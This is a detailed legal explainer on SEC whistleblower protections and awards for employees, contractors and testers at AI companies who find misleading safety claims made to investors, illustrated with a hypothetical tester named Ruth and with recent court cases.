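Section 21F forbids employers from discriminating against a whistleblower "in the terms and conditions of employment". The SEC says the protection generally applies to employees. That leaves out many of the people who look for flaws in AI models, because companies hire them as freelancers or through outside firms.

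A worker whose agreement calls her a "contractor" may still be an employee. When a federal statute leaves "employee" undefined, courts usually apply the test from the Supreme Court's decision in *Nationwide Mutual v. Darden* (1992). They mainly consider how far the company controls the way the person works, along with factors such as who supplies the equipment and how long the relationship lasts. A tester who spends a year at the company's office, on its laptop and under its manager, may be an employee even if an agency pays her. Someone who tests models from home in her own way and collects a fee for each flaw almost certainly isn't.

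An outside evaluator can't legally punish its own staff for writing to the SEC about a client. But the AI company can end the evaluator's contract or cut off its access to the model. Section 21F probably offers no claim against the AI company for doing so, because neither action changes the terms of anyone's employment there. This seems to be a weakness, since cutting off access is the obvious way to punish an outside tester. The evaluator's staff can still apply for an award, and the SEC's rule against impeding reports protects people who aren't employees.

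Protection for former employees is less certain. Suppose Ruth resigns, writes to the SEC, and learns that her old manager is telling other labs not to hire her. Her lawyer would rely on *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), in which the Supreme Court read "employees" in a civil rights law to include former ones, partly because bad references are a common form of retaliation. The company would reply that Ruth no longer had any terms of employment. It could cite *Stanley v. City of Sanford* (2025), in which the Supreme Court refused to let a retired firefighter sue over her benefits under a disability law worded to cover people who hold or want a job.

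If a new employer fires a whistleblower over her earlier tip, she has a stronger claim. Section 21F forbids retaliation by any employer, and its wording does not require the tip to have been about that employer.

### Staff in London or Zurich

Several of the largest American AI developers employ researchers in London and Zurich. The federal courts have given those researchers little reason to rely on Section 21F for protection against retaliation.

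Liu Meng-Lin, the Siemens employee who lost his case in 2014, had argued that retaliation protection should cover people abroad because they can receive SEC awards. According to the law firm Orrick's note *Second Circuit Holds Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Does Not Apply Extraterritorially* (2014), the New York appeals court was willing to assume that he was right about awards, but it found nothing in the law's text or history to suggest that Congress meant to regulate how foreign employers treat staff abroad.

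Tayo Daramola had more connection with the United States than Liu, who had hardly any. FindLaw's *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc* reproduces the 2024 opinion in his case, which matters greatly for AI companies because it comes from the appeals court that covers California. Daramola, a Canadian living in Montreal, worked remotely for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary. He led a project to install online store software at American colleges, under American supervisors and on Oracle's American servers. He came to believe that Oracle was selling features it couldn't deliver, and he reported this to Oracle America and the SEC. He alleged that Oracle then took him off the project and that his supervisor lowered his performance rating. He resigned and sued in California.

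The court rejected Daramola's claims under Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley. Neither law's retaliation provision applies abroad, so he had to show that his case was domestic. The court looked at where his employment was based. He lived in Canada and worked for a Canadian company under a contract governed by Canadian law, and the court gave those facts more weight than his having American supervisors and customers. His use of a server in California didn't help him, because so much of the world's internet traffic passes through the United States. His claims under California law failed for similar reasons.

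The judges did leave the question slightly open. Daramola hadn't argued that Dodd-Frank's retaliation provision has a different purpose from the one in Sarbanes-Oxley. A later plaintiff could argue that its purpose is to get information to the SEC, and that a report to the SEC is therefore domestic enough. The court also agreed with an earlier decision that an overseas worker might be covered if the job were closely intertwined with the American parent. But the plaintiff in that earlier case, Garvey, an American who worked for Morgan Stanley in Tokyo and Hong Kong, lost his Sarbanes-Oxley claim even though he said that people in New York had organized the retaliation.

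A researcher with a British contract at a lab's London subsidiary probably has no Dodd-Frank retaliation claim, even if her manager sits in San Francisco and everyone uses the same systems. A Californian whom the American company sends to Zurich for three months on her usual contract and payroll has a much stronger claim.

Local law may help a worker more in London than in Zurich. British law protects workers who tell their employer about a crime or a danger to health and safety, and it doesn't cap their compensation. A report to the SEC has to meet stricter conditions to be protected, because the SEC isn't among the outside bodies the British government has approved to receive such reports. Switzerland has no general whistleblower statute for private companies, and compensation for an abusive dismissal can't exceed six months' pay. Giving a Swiss business secret to a foreign authority can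 also be a crime there, so a researcher in Zurich should see a Swiss lawyer before she sends the SEC any documents. She can still seek an SEC award, because the SEC doesn't require whistleblowers to live or work in the United States.

### When the SEC brings the case itself

The SEC can charge an employer with retaliation whether or not the worker sues. A worker's arbitration agreement with the employer doesn't prevent this, because the SEC isn't a party to it. The case can result in a fine and embarrassment for the company, but it doesn't restore the worker's job or salary.

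The head trader at Paradigm Capital, a hedge fund adviser, told the SEC about trades between a fund and a brokerage that Paradigm's owner also owned. According to the SEC (2014), the firm learned of his report and removed him as head trader, told him to investigate the conduct he had reported, and made him a full-time compliance assistant with nobody to supervise. He eventually resigned. In 2014, Paradigm and its owner agreed to pay about $2.2 million, but $1.7 million of that was for investors in the fund, and the penalty was only $300,000. The trader did better than most. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Awards Whistleblower in Paradigm Capital Case* (2015) reports that he received more than $600,000, the maximum 30% award.

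Two years later the agency brought a case about retaliation alone, against International Game Technology, the slot machine maker in *Van Asdale*. An employee with years of good reviews had told senior managers and the SEC that the company's cost accounting might be distorting its financial statements (SEC, 2016). Within weeks the company took him off important assignments, and about three months later it fired him. Its internal investigation found no misstatements in the accounts, but it still agreed to pay $500,000. This is good evidence that the SEC will protect a worker whose suspicion may have been wrong, though the penalty was too small to qualify for a whistleblower award.

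In December 2016, SandRidge Energy, an oil and gas producer, agreed to a $1.4 million penalty over restrictive exit agreements and the firing of an employee who had internally questioned its reserve figures. The SEC could hardly bring that retaliation charge today, because *Digital Realty* limits the agency in the same way it limits workers.

The SEC's case against Adam Rogas is closest to Ruth's situation. Rogas ran NS8, a private start-up that sold fraud-detection software. An employee complained that the company was overstating its number of paying customers. In 2022, the SEC alleged that Rogas restricted the employee's access to company systems to stop him from communicating with the agency, then fired him. The SEC also included a retaliation charge in a 2021 fraud suit against GPB Capital, a private investment firm with more than 17,000 investors.

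Gaia, a listed video streaming company, agreed in 2023 to pay $2 million to settle with the SEC, which found that it had overstated its paying subscribers and retaliated against a whistleblower (SEC, 2023). *Gaia to Pay SEC $2m for 2019 Misstatements, Whistleblower Firing* (Silver, 2023) reports that Gaia had dismissed the person "for cause" over "unfounded complaints", one of them about the subscriber count. The $2 million covered both violations, so it is hard to tell how much of it was for the retaliation.

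That makes six cases in nine years. The SEC's list, last updated in April 2025, has no retaliation case after Gaia, and its 2025 annual report doesn't mention retaliation enforcement. Any later case has attracted little notice. A worker should treat an SEC charge as a remote possibility and plan on bringing her own lawsuit.

### An engineer's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026, three days before SpaceX listed its shares. The case has drawn attention as a test of whether an AI company can fire someone for raising safety concerns, but Kim's claims are under California law.

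Kim joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. He says Elon Musk expected proper safety testing, but that his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored those instructions and resisted safeguards for the Grok chatbot. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes repeated complaints to supervisors. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present on safety to xAI's leaders.

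No court had ruled on Kim's allegations when he filed them. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the early coverage does not include the company's account of why he left.

Kim accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge, and asks for an unspecified sum. Neither news report mentions a complaint to the SEC. If he made none before September 2025, he has no claim under Section 21F. Sarbanes-Oxley would be little help either, because xAI was still private when it fired him.

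The subject of Kim's complaints would also be an obstacle under Section 21F. Kim argues in his lawsuit that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would break the law, by spreading discrimination or helping people obtain weapons of mass destruction. That wording suits California's statute, but for Section 21F he would have needed to connect the neglect to investors, perhaps by showing that xAI had promised them safety tests it wasn't running. If he had emailed that to the SEC and xAI had fired him for it, he would probably have had until at least September 2028 to sue for double back pay.

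## Who can be paid an award, and for what information?

To earn an award, a tipster must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a covered action. Ruth, who ran the tests that contradict her company's slide, could probably meet these conditions. The company's lawyer probably couldn't, and its head of compliance might have to wait four months to qualify.

### Individuals who come forward voluntarily

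Only individuals qualify for an award, so a nonprofit that catches an AI developer lying to investors can't claim one, though its researchers can. The SEC also can't pay people who learned their information while working for a foreign government. That excludes testers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines new models.

A tip is voluntary if the tipster sends it before investigators ask her about the subject. Under the SEC's rules, the questions can come from the SEC, a congressional investigation, another federal authority, a state attorney general or a securities regulator. AI companies attract a lot of official attention, so their staff can easily fail this condition. Suppose a Senate committee investigating exaggerated security claims writes to Ruth in June, and she files with the SEC in July. Her tip isn't voluntary, even if she was free to ignore the letter.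 It would count as voluntary if she had already volunteered the same information to one of those authorities before the SEC contacted her.

An official inquiry stops a later tip from counting as voluntary only if it was directed to the tipster or someone representing her. If the SEC demands documents from Ruth's company, employees it hasn't contacted can still volunteer information, though by then they may struggle to tell it anything new. People who already have a legal duty to report to the SEC, such as a court-ordered monitor with that duty, aren't volunteering.

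### Original information

Information can be original if it comes from the tipster's own knowledge, meaning facts she didn't get from public sources. Ruth's test results and the email she found both qualify. She could also use something a colleague told her over lunch, because the rules cover what people learn in business and social conversations.

Independent analysis can begin with public material, but the SEC explained in 2020 that the analyst must draw out important insights that aren't apparent from the material itself. For example, an unpaid tester might read a developer's claim that its model resists 97% of attacks, send the model 10,000 attacks of the kind described, and find that it resists about half. The tester has produced something new, unlike a person who forwards a critical news article and adds that it looks like fraud.

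A later tipster can be eligible for an award for information that materially adds to what the SEC already knows. If a colleague has already sent in the slide, Ruth could still qualify by sending the email that shows the executive had seen her results.

### Information that led to the case

A tip "leads to" a successful SEC case if it is specific, credible and timely enough to make staff open an investigation, reopen a closed one or look into different conduct, and the case is based at least partly on the conduct reported in the tip. If staff are already investigating that conduct, the tip must significantly contribute to the case's success. According to the SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2025), a tip can do this by saving staff significant time or resources, or by allowing them to bring successful claims they otherwise couldn't.

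The claimant in that order received no award, despite sending a tip one day before the SEC opened its investigation. The staff said that several news articles had prompted the investigation and that they never saw the tip. The SEC had closed the tip without passing it to investigators because it was general and repeated public information. The SEC relied on a declaration from its own staff, which an outsider has little means of checking.

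A tip that an AI company "exaggerates its safety" could easily end up the same way. Ruth can name the slide, the executive, the funds that saw it and where the company keeps her results. Even if the SEC were already investigating the company's revenue figures, her tip might lead it to investigate the company's claims about the model, which would also count.

### Lawyers, directors, compliance staff and auditors

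The SEC's rules exclude some people whose work involves keeping a client's secrets or dealing with suspected wrongdoing. They do this by treating what these people learn at work as if it didn't come from independent knowledge or analysis. The outcome depends on how a person learned something as well as on her job. Here is how it might work for five people who discover that the 97% figure is false:

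| Role | How she found out | Can she seek an award immediately? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | She ran the tests | Yes, unless her main duties count as compliance |
| In-house lawyer | The executive asked her for legal advice about the slide | Usually not, and waiting doesn't help |
| Head of compliance | Ruth reported it to her | Generally not for 120 days |
| Board member | The chief executive told her that an employee had alleged fraud | Generally not for 120 days |
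| Unpaid outside tester | She attacked the public version of the model | Yes |

**The lawyer** is the least likely to receive an award. The rules exclude information a lawyer obtained while representing a client, and information from communications covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. The privilege exclusion also applies to non-lawyers, so Ruth would have a problem if her only evidence were a memo from the company's lawyers.

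A lawyer can still qualify if her profession's rules let her disclose the information. An SEC rule lets lawyers report some serious violations to prevent substantial financial injury to investors, but it covers only lawyers for companies that are public or have filed to go public. A lawyer at a private AI company depends on state rules. California's are among the strictest. They let a lawyer reveal a client's secret to prevent a crime likely to kill or seriously injure someone, but not to prevent a purely financial fraud. A California lawyer may therefore have to keep quiet about the misleading slide, even if she could report a deadly crime outside the SEC's authority.

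**Officers and directors** are excluded if someone else told them about alleged misconduct, or if they learned of it through the company's system for handling possible violations. A board member who notices herself that a company slide doesn't match a test report is in a better position to qualify, because she isn't relying on anyone's allegation. The SEC's definition of an officer includes vice presidents, so the exclusion can apply to many employees at some start-ups.

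**Compliance and internal audit staff** are excluded if compliance or internal audit is their main duty and they obtained the information because of that work. The same applies to people at outside firms that a company hires to do this work or to investigate possible violations of law.

**Outside accountants** are excluded if they learned of a client's violation during work that federal securities law requires an independent accountant to do. Many private companies are audited only because their investors or lenders want it. An accountant on such an audit may fall outside this exclusion but would still have professional duties of confidentiality to consider.

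None of these people can get around the rules by giving the information to a friend who then files a tip. The friend is excluded too, unless the tip is about possible violations involving the person who supplied the information.

Everyone in these groups except the lawyers can use three exceptions. One applies when a person reasonably believes that telling the SEC is necessary to stop conduct likely to cause substantial injury to the finances or property of the company or its investors. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2011, it expected that the whistleblower would usually have to show that managers knew a violation was imminent and weren't trying to prevent it. The head of compliance could use this exception if the company planned to take $200 million from venture funds on Friday and the chief executive refused to correct the slide. The possibility that the model might help someone build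 a weapon wouldn't be enough by itself, because the injury must be to finances or property.

Another exception applies if she reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation, for example by deleting Ruth's test logs. Otherwise she can wait 120 days after giving the information to her supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer. If it was clear when she received the information that one of them already knew it, the 120 days start that day.

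The SEC has paid people under these exceptions. In 2014 it awarded more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties after the company failed to act on an internal report within 120 days. In 2015 a compliance officer received between $1.4 million and $1.6 million under the exception for substantial injury.

### Is a safety team a compliance team?

The rules don't define "compliance", and the SEC wrote them years before AI developers had large safety teams. The question of whether safety work counts as compliance would come up when the SEC's staff reviewed a claim, since the company has no part in deciding awards. No published decision seems to have addressed it.

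Ruth measures how well a model resists attacks. Her results may be useful to the compliance department, but she isn't checking whether the company obeys the law, so her job looks like research or product testing.

Other safety jobs are harder to classify, especially now that some safety practices are legal duties. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who spends most of her time checking that each new model meets that framework is doing compliance work in the ordinary sense, whatever her job title. She could argue that the exclusion is meant for people who handle suspected securities violations, but its wording isn't limited to them.

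The same distinction applies to policy teams. Someone who prepares the safety reports that SB 53 requires might well count as compliance staff, but someone who lobbies Congress or writes papers on AI regulation probably wouldn't.

Two limits on the exclusion help safety staff. It applies only if a person's principal duties involve compliance, so a researcher who spends one day a week on framework checks should fall outside it. It also applies only to information obtained because of that compliance role, so a full-time framework checker who sees the 97% slide at an all-staff meeting can argue that she learned of it like any other employee.

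Outside evaluators face a similar problem if a developer hires their firm to confirm that the developer is following its own framework, or to investigate a possible breach of the law, but an unpaid tester whom nobody hired does not.

Someone whose main job is checking the framework should assume that the SEC might treat her as compliance staff. She can email the agency immediately to gain protection from retaliation, and submit the information again once 120 days have passed since her internal report. The rules don't make clear whether the SEC would then pay her for information she had already sent it before the 120 days were up.

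### The other 120-day rule

Compliance staff have to wait *at least* 120 days. A separate rule gives people who report inside their company *up to* 120 days to file with the SEC and keep the date of their internal report.

Say Ruth reports the slide through the company's whistleblower hotline on March 1. A colleague tips off the SEC on April 1, and Ruth files her own form on June 1. When it considers awards, the SEC treats Ruth's information as if it had arrived on March 1, before her colleague's. She would lose that advantage if she waited until August to file.

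The internal report must go through the company's whistleblower, legal or compliance procedures. A remark to her manager may not count unless those procedures tell staff to raise problems with their managers. She also has to prove when she made the report, so she should keep a copy.

Reporting internally can make Ruth's tip more valuable. Suppose her report prompts the company to investigate, and it finds false figures in 12 other presentations and gives everything to the SEC. Ruth can get credit for that information even though she never had it, but she must send her own information to the SEC within 120 days of reporting it internally.

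The whistleblower in *Jane Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) had reported misconduct to her company but hadn't sent the information directly to the SEC within 120 days. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many disputes over awards, ruled against her. It held that the SEC was entitled to refuse her an exemption, as Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Who Reported Internally Loses Bid for SEC Award* (2026) reports.

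People who first report to Congress, a federal agency, a state attorney general or a state securities regulator can also keep the date of that report when they later report to the SEC. A tip to California's attorney general would therefore count, but one to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which collects reports of AI safety incidents under SB 53, apparently would not.

If both 120-day periods start when a head of compliance tells the general counsel, she becomes eligible for an award just as her time to keep the earlier date runs out. She has more time to act only if her waiting period began earlier because senior people already knew.

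The SEC applies the earlier date only when deciding awards, so it doesn't protect anyone from retaliation. If Ruth uses the hotline on March 1, loses her job on March 10 and files with the SEC on April 1, her award claim dates from March 1, but she can't sue under Section 21F.

### People who go to a journalist first

Someone who talks to a journalist before filing with the SEC can easily lose an award. AI workers do sometimes get results by going to the press, as when OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements in 2024 after journalists wrote about them.

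Desiree Fixler's case closely parallels one involving a false claim about AI safety. Fixler worked for an affiliate of DWS, an asset manager that said it followed certain environmental, social and governance standards when investing. She told her superiors that these statements were misleading, and lost her job in March 2021. She then went to the *Wall Street Journal*, which published her allegations on August 1. The SEC opened an investigation that day and contacted her two days later. She filed a Form TCR the next day.

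In 2023 a DWS subsidiary agreed to pay a $19 million penalty. An award for that case could have been $1.9 million to $5.7 million if the SEC collected the full amount. In April 2026 the agency refused to pay Fixler anything because it had contacted her before she contacted it. Kohn and Yoder attached the SEC's order to the appeal they filed for her the next month (*Petition for Review*, 2026).

Fixler pointed out that SEC staff had called her cooperation voluntary in an email, on a video call and at a meeting. The agency replied that its staff can't promise an award by describing an interview that way. If an AI employee gets a similar email, "voluntary" may mean only that she doesn't have to answer.

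Eight days after the order against Fixler, the D.C. Circuit accepted the SEC's reading of the rule in another case. In that case, a man known as John Doe had told journalists about misconduct at a large company. A congressional committee wrote to him within days, the SEC contacted him in the following months, and he filed a Form TCR more than 11 months after that first contact. According to Courthouse News, two other whistleblowers received $12 million in the same matter.

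In *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the court rejected Doe's argument that the SEC was punishing him for speaking to journalists. Judge Rogers (2026) explained that Doe could have told the SEC first, or told it and the press at the same time. The court refused to consider Doe's argument that "voluntarily" simply means "of one's own free will" because he hadn't raised it with the SEC.

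The court did order the SEC to reconsider Doe's request for a waiver. The SEC can waive its requirements when doing so is in the public interest and consistent with protecting investors, but it had rejected his request in a footnote without explaining why it had granted waivers to others. After the court declined to rehear the rest of the case, Doe asked the Supreme Court for more time to appeal (*Doe Application for Extension to File Cert*, 2026).

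In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled against a different man, who had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* reports that he didn't give the SEC the same information until its investigation was well under way. The vote was 2–1, according to *D.C. Circuit Sets Harmful Precedent for Media-First Whistleblowers* (Jones, 2026). The majority held that his late submission hadn't contributed to the case, though what he told the journalist had started the investigation. Jones, who is fighting a whistleblower case of her own in Florida, says an SEC official had urged the journalist to tell him to file.

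This ruling creates a second risk for people who go to the press. Fixler lost because the SEC called her before she filed. An AI researcher who files before anyone calls could still lose if a news article, rather than her form, prompted the investigation.

That seems to be what happened to two people who published their findings online and then sent the SEC their forms on time. The SEC denied them awards in September 2025, and they appealed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of NWC’s Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC*, the SEC now pays only if the form itself prompts the investigation, even when it contains the same facts as the published article.

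Stephen Kohn, who chairs the center and represents Fixler, argues that the SEC should pay people like these because they often give investigators their best leads. He told Whistleblower Network News that the September ruling would discourage people from going to the media and so harm investigations. In a law review comment, Schepis (2025) argues that denying such people awards undermines the aims of Dodd-Frank. The National Whistleblower Center's *NWC Amicus Brief* (2026) adds that the SEC has recognized how much the news media help its enforcement work.

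They also argue from the text. Information from a news article can still be "original" if the tipster was the journalist's source. The SEC's rules also treat a person as the original source of information she gave to someone else who then passed it to the agency. It would be odd to write those provisions and then refuse to pay her because the information reached the SEC through a newspaper.

The SEC answers that originality is only one of the conditions. The statute provides awards for information that a person gives "to the Commission", and Congress wanted people to go there early. This is a good argument against someone who waits months until investigators call, but a much weaker one against someone who publishes an article on Monday and files on Wednesday, since the SEC loses almost nothing by the delay. The agency could grant a waiver in such a case, but there is no guarantee that it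 would.

An AI employee who wants to both report to the SEC and speak to a journalist can avoid the problem by filing with the SEC first. But filing first doesn't make the interview safe. In *UL v. Callington* (2025), a company sued a whistleblower for breaching his confidentiality agreements. A federal court in Illinois found that his disclosure of confidential company information to the media was unprotected, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's note *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025).

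### Tipsters who took part in the fraud

The SEC can pay awards to some people who helped commit a fraud, because they often know the most about it. It may reduce an award after considering how large a part the person played, what their job was and how much they gained.

Suppose a designer at Ruth's company knew the real result was 61% but typed 97% on the slide because the executive told him to. He can still seek an award, but the executive who planned the deception has little chance of getting one. When the SEC decides whether sanctions exceed $1 million, and when it calculates an award, it excludes any money the tipster himself has to pay. It also excludes money paid by a company whose liability rests substantially on conduct the tipster directed, planned or initiated.

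This can eliminate an award even for someone who played a smaller part. If the SEC orders the company to pay $900,000 and the designer to pay $200,000, the sanctions total $1.1 million. But only the company's $900,000 counts toward the designer's claim, so he gets nothing. Ruth, who did nothing wrong, could still receive an award based on the full amount collected.

Sending a tip doesn't give a whistleblower immunity. The SEC can still bring a case against them, though it will take their cooperation into account, and the Justice Department decides separately whether to prosecute. A whistleblower convicted of a crime related to the SEC's case can't receive an award.

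The Internal Revenue Service can be more generous than the SEC to whistleblowers who took part in the wrongdoing. Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker, told the US government how the Swiss bank helped Americans evade tax. He went to prison for his own part in it, and in 2012 the IRS paid him $104 million. Under Section 21F, a conviction like his would have disqualified him from any award. Anyone at an AI company who helped mislead investors should therefore see a criminal defense lawyer before sending the SEC a signed account of what happened.

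## How much is an award, and how likely is one?

If Ruth meets every condition and the SEC wins a case over the slide, her award could be a few hundred thousand dollars if the company is a struggling start-up, or tens of millions if it is a large lab. But in recent years, at most about one tip in a hundred has led to an award, and whistleblowers usually wait years for the money.

### Money ordered and money collected

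All the penalties, illegal profits and interest that the defendants owe count toward the $1 million threshold, even if the SEC collects only part of the money.

The SEC can add up the sanctions from separate cases that arise from the same facts. If it settles with a start-up for $700,000 and later wins $600,000 from the founder over the same false slide, the $1.3 million total exceeds the $1 million threshold for an award.

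The 10% to 30% range covers all the whistleblowers in a case combined. If Ruth and a colleague both qualify, the SEC can't give them more than 30% in total. It may divide the money unequally, depending mostly on whose information mattered more and who sent it first.

An award doesn't reduce what cheated investors get back, because the SEC pays it from a separate fund. According to the SEC, the fund paid whistleblowers about $170 million in fiscal year 2025 and held about $319 million at year's end. The agency granted about $60 million in new awards that year, so most of that $170 million must have gone to people who won awards in earlier years.

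### What raises or lowers the percentage

The SEC has discretion over the percentage, but the eCFR's *Criteria for determining amount of award*, the government's online copy of the rule, limits it to a fixed list of factors. Four of them can raise an award:

- how significant the information was
- how much the whistleblower helped afterwards
- how strong the law enforcement interest was, for instance because the fraud was still going on
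- whether the whistleblower used the company's own reporting system

The SEC calls the significance of the information "a critical driver". Ruth's email may count for more than the slide and her test results because it is evidence of what the executive knew, which an investigator would find much harder to learn. She could also help by explaining how the tests worked and suggesting which engineers to interview.

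Three factors can lower an award: unreasonable delay, involvement in the wrongdoing, and interference with the company's reporting system. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards for delay, four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, and none for interference.

Delay is a particular temptation for people with equity. Suppose Ruth finds the false figure in January but waits until November, so that she can first sell shares in a tender offer at a price the false figure helped to inflate. The SEC could reduce her award for the delay and also for the profit. (Selling shares while she knew about the fraud could get her into worse trouble than that.)

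For smaller cases the SEC usually skips most of this weighing. If it doesn't expect the maximum award to exceed $5 million, and none of the negative factors applies, it presumes that the whistleblowers should get the full 30%. The presumption therefore covers cases in which the SEC and other authorities expect to collect up to about $16.7 million. That would include most of the AI start-up cases so far that passed the threshold. The SEC can still pay less if the whistleblower gave only limited help, or if a maximum award would be against the public interest.

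Above that level it has to choose a percentage, but it can't choose a lower one just because the award looks too large.

### A failed start-up and a large lab

Suppose a court orders a failed AI start-up to pay $10 million, and the SEC collects $3 million before the money runs out. Even if the company had paid in full, a whistleblower could have received at most 30% of the $10 million, or $3 million, so the presumption applies. She receives 30% of the $3 million the SEC collected, or $900,000, and would have received nothing if the SEC had collected nothing.

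An award is a percentage of the money collected, so it can grow if more comes in later. The program's first whistleblower received nearly $50,000 in 2012, and further collections had raised the total to nearly $200,000 by 2014. But a failed start-up has often spent its investors' money on computing power and salaries, so there may be little left to collect.

Suppose a large lab misleads its investors and pays $100 million. The presumption doesn't apply, so the award could fall anywhere from $10 million to $30 million. An employee who supplied the central evidence and spent two years helping investigators might hope for an award near the top of that range. Someone who sent one useful document late in the investigation should expect much less.

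A whistleblower can also earn money from a "related action", a case based on the same information but brought by another authority, such as the Justice Department or a state attorney general. The percentage is again between 10% and 30%, though the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) allows it to differ from the one in the SEC's case. If prosecutors charged the founder of the failed start-up and collected another $2 million, the whistleblower could receive up to $600,000 more. To qualify, her information must have helped their case, and they must have received it from her or through the SEC. The SEC won't count the same payment twice if it satisfies both orders.

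A whistleblower can't get an award for a related action if the SEC's own case was too small to qualify. If the SEC's case ends in sanctions of $109,000, as its case against GenesisAI did, the whistleblower gets nothing from the program even if prosecutors later recover $20 million.

### From tip to payment

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | SEC staff collect documents and question witnesses | Often two years or more for fraud |
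| Enforcement case | The defendants settle or fight in court | From months to several years |
| Notice of Covered Action | The SEC lists the case on its website as one that may qualify for an award | After the final order |
| Claim | The whistleblower files a second form, Form WB-APP | 90 days from the notice |
| Preliminary decision | SEC staff recommend an award or a denial | No deadline |
| Response | The whistleblower can ask for the record and contest the recommendation | Usually 60 days, or 30 for a summary denial |
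| Final decision | The SEC grants or denies the award | No deadline |
| Appeal | The whistleblower can go to a federal appeals court | 30 days to file |
| Payment | The SEC pays from its fund | After it collects the money and every claimant's appeal is over |

The estimate for the investigation comes from the SEC, which says that fraud cases can take two or more years to produce results. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reprints the statement.

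The 90-day window for claiming an award is the easiest stage to miss. Sending a tip doesn't count as a claim, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) a late claim "will be barred". By the time the SEC posts the notice that opens the window, a tipster may have changed jobs and stopped checking the SEC's website. If a related action is still unfinished when the whistleblower claims her SEC award, she must file again within 90 days of the final order in that action, according to the eCFR.

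The later stages of a claim can be slow. The DWS subsidiary settled in 2023, but the SEC didn't issue its final refusal of Desiree Fixler's claim until April 2026. A person who wins an award may also have to wait for payment, because the SEC withholds it while anyone else who claimed an award in the same case is still appealing.

The SEC Whistleblower Reform Act, the bill to protect internal reports, would also generally require the agency to make its initial decision on a claim within a year. That would help, though it wouldn't shorten the investigation or make a bankrupt company pay.

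### Three years of awards

The SEC's fiscal year runs from October to September. The award and enforcement figures in this table come from *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), a comparison of the SEC's annual results by the law firm WilmerHale.

| Fiscal year | Whistleblower awards | People | Average award | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million | 583 |
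| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.25 million | 456 |
| 2026 | More than $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million | 348 |

Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the agency denied all 24 claims it decided between October and December 2025, the first quarter of its 2026 fiscal year. A government shutdown took up nearly half of that quarter, which may help explain why the agency decided so few claims, but not why it denied them all.

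In August, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reported $88 million in awards so far that year. The article's own figures contradict its headline. Even if the two people whose award amounts the SEC had withheld are included, $88 million among 27 people is about $3.3 million each, well above the 2025 average of $1.25 million. The final average for 2026 was also nearly double that of 2025. 2025 wasn't the lowest year either, since the only award in fiscal year 2012 was for nearly $50,000.

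According to the article, three people had received $77 million of the $88 million, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. One very large award can double the average for a year. In 2023 a single whistleblower got $279 million, nearly half of that year's total. So a worker at an AI company shouldn't expect anything close to the average award of $2.4 million. The typical award in the first ten months of fiscal year 2026 was closer to a year's pay for a senior researcher.

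Some of the awards in 2025 went to people in roughly Ruth's position. The SEC gave more than $4.5 million to employees who worked together to expose their employer's false statements about an investment project. It gave about $2 million to someone whose tip started an investigation into an ongoing investment fraud.

The SEC published its whistleblower report for 2026 on November 16. Smoak calls the report thin on detail and thinks the SEC is still stingy with awards, but also sees signs that the SEC strongly supports the program.

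### What are the odds?

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2025 and granted awards to 48 people. The odds of an award are better than the ratio of those numbers, about 1 in 560, for two reasons.

Two individuals sent about 12,000 of those tips, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. Without them, the total is about 15,000. Also, most of the people who received awards in 2025 sent their tips years earlier, when the SEC received far fewer (about 5,200 in 2019 and 6,900 in 2020). At 48 to 65 a year, awards come to around 1% of the annual tips from that period. The rate will probably fall as tips from 2021 onwards reach the award stage, because the number of tips has risen much faster than the number of awards.

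People who claim an award have better odds, but most are still denied. In 2025 the SEC denied awards to 275 individuals, nearly six for each person it paid. Some of those claims had no chance, and the agency permanently barred five people that year under its rule on frivolous claims. Others came from people whose tips never reached the investigators or didn't help them.

The pool behind these figures includes people who are angry about a falling share price and people who send the SEC newspaper articles. Ruth has much better evidence, so her odds are surely above 1%. Nobody outside the agency can say how far above, because the SEC doesn't publish success rates for employees with documents.

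If she puts her chance of a $900,000 award at 5%, the tip is worth an average of $45,000 to her before tax and any lawyer's fee, or about six weeks of her $400,000 salary. That is a poor return if she thinks she might lose her job over it. With a 5% chance of $20 million for a tip about a large lab, the average is $1 million, and the award starts to look like a reason to take the risk.

### Fewer cases to earn an award from

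The SEC brought 40% fewer enforcement actions in 2026 than in 2024. The number had already fallen 26% from 2023 to 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results*.

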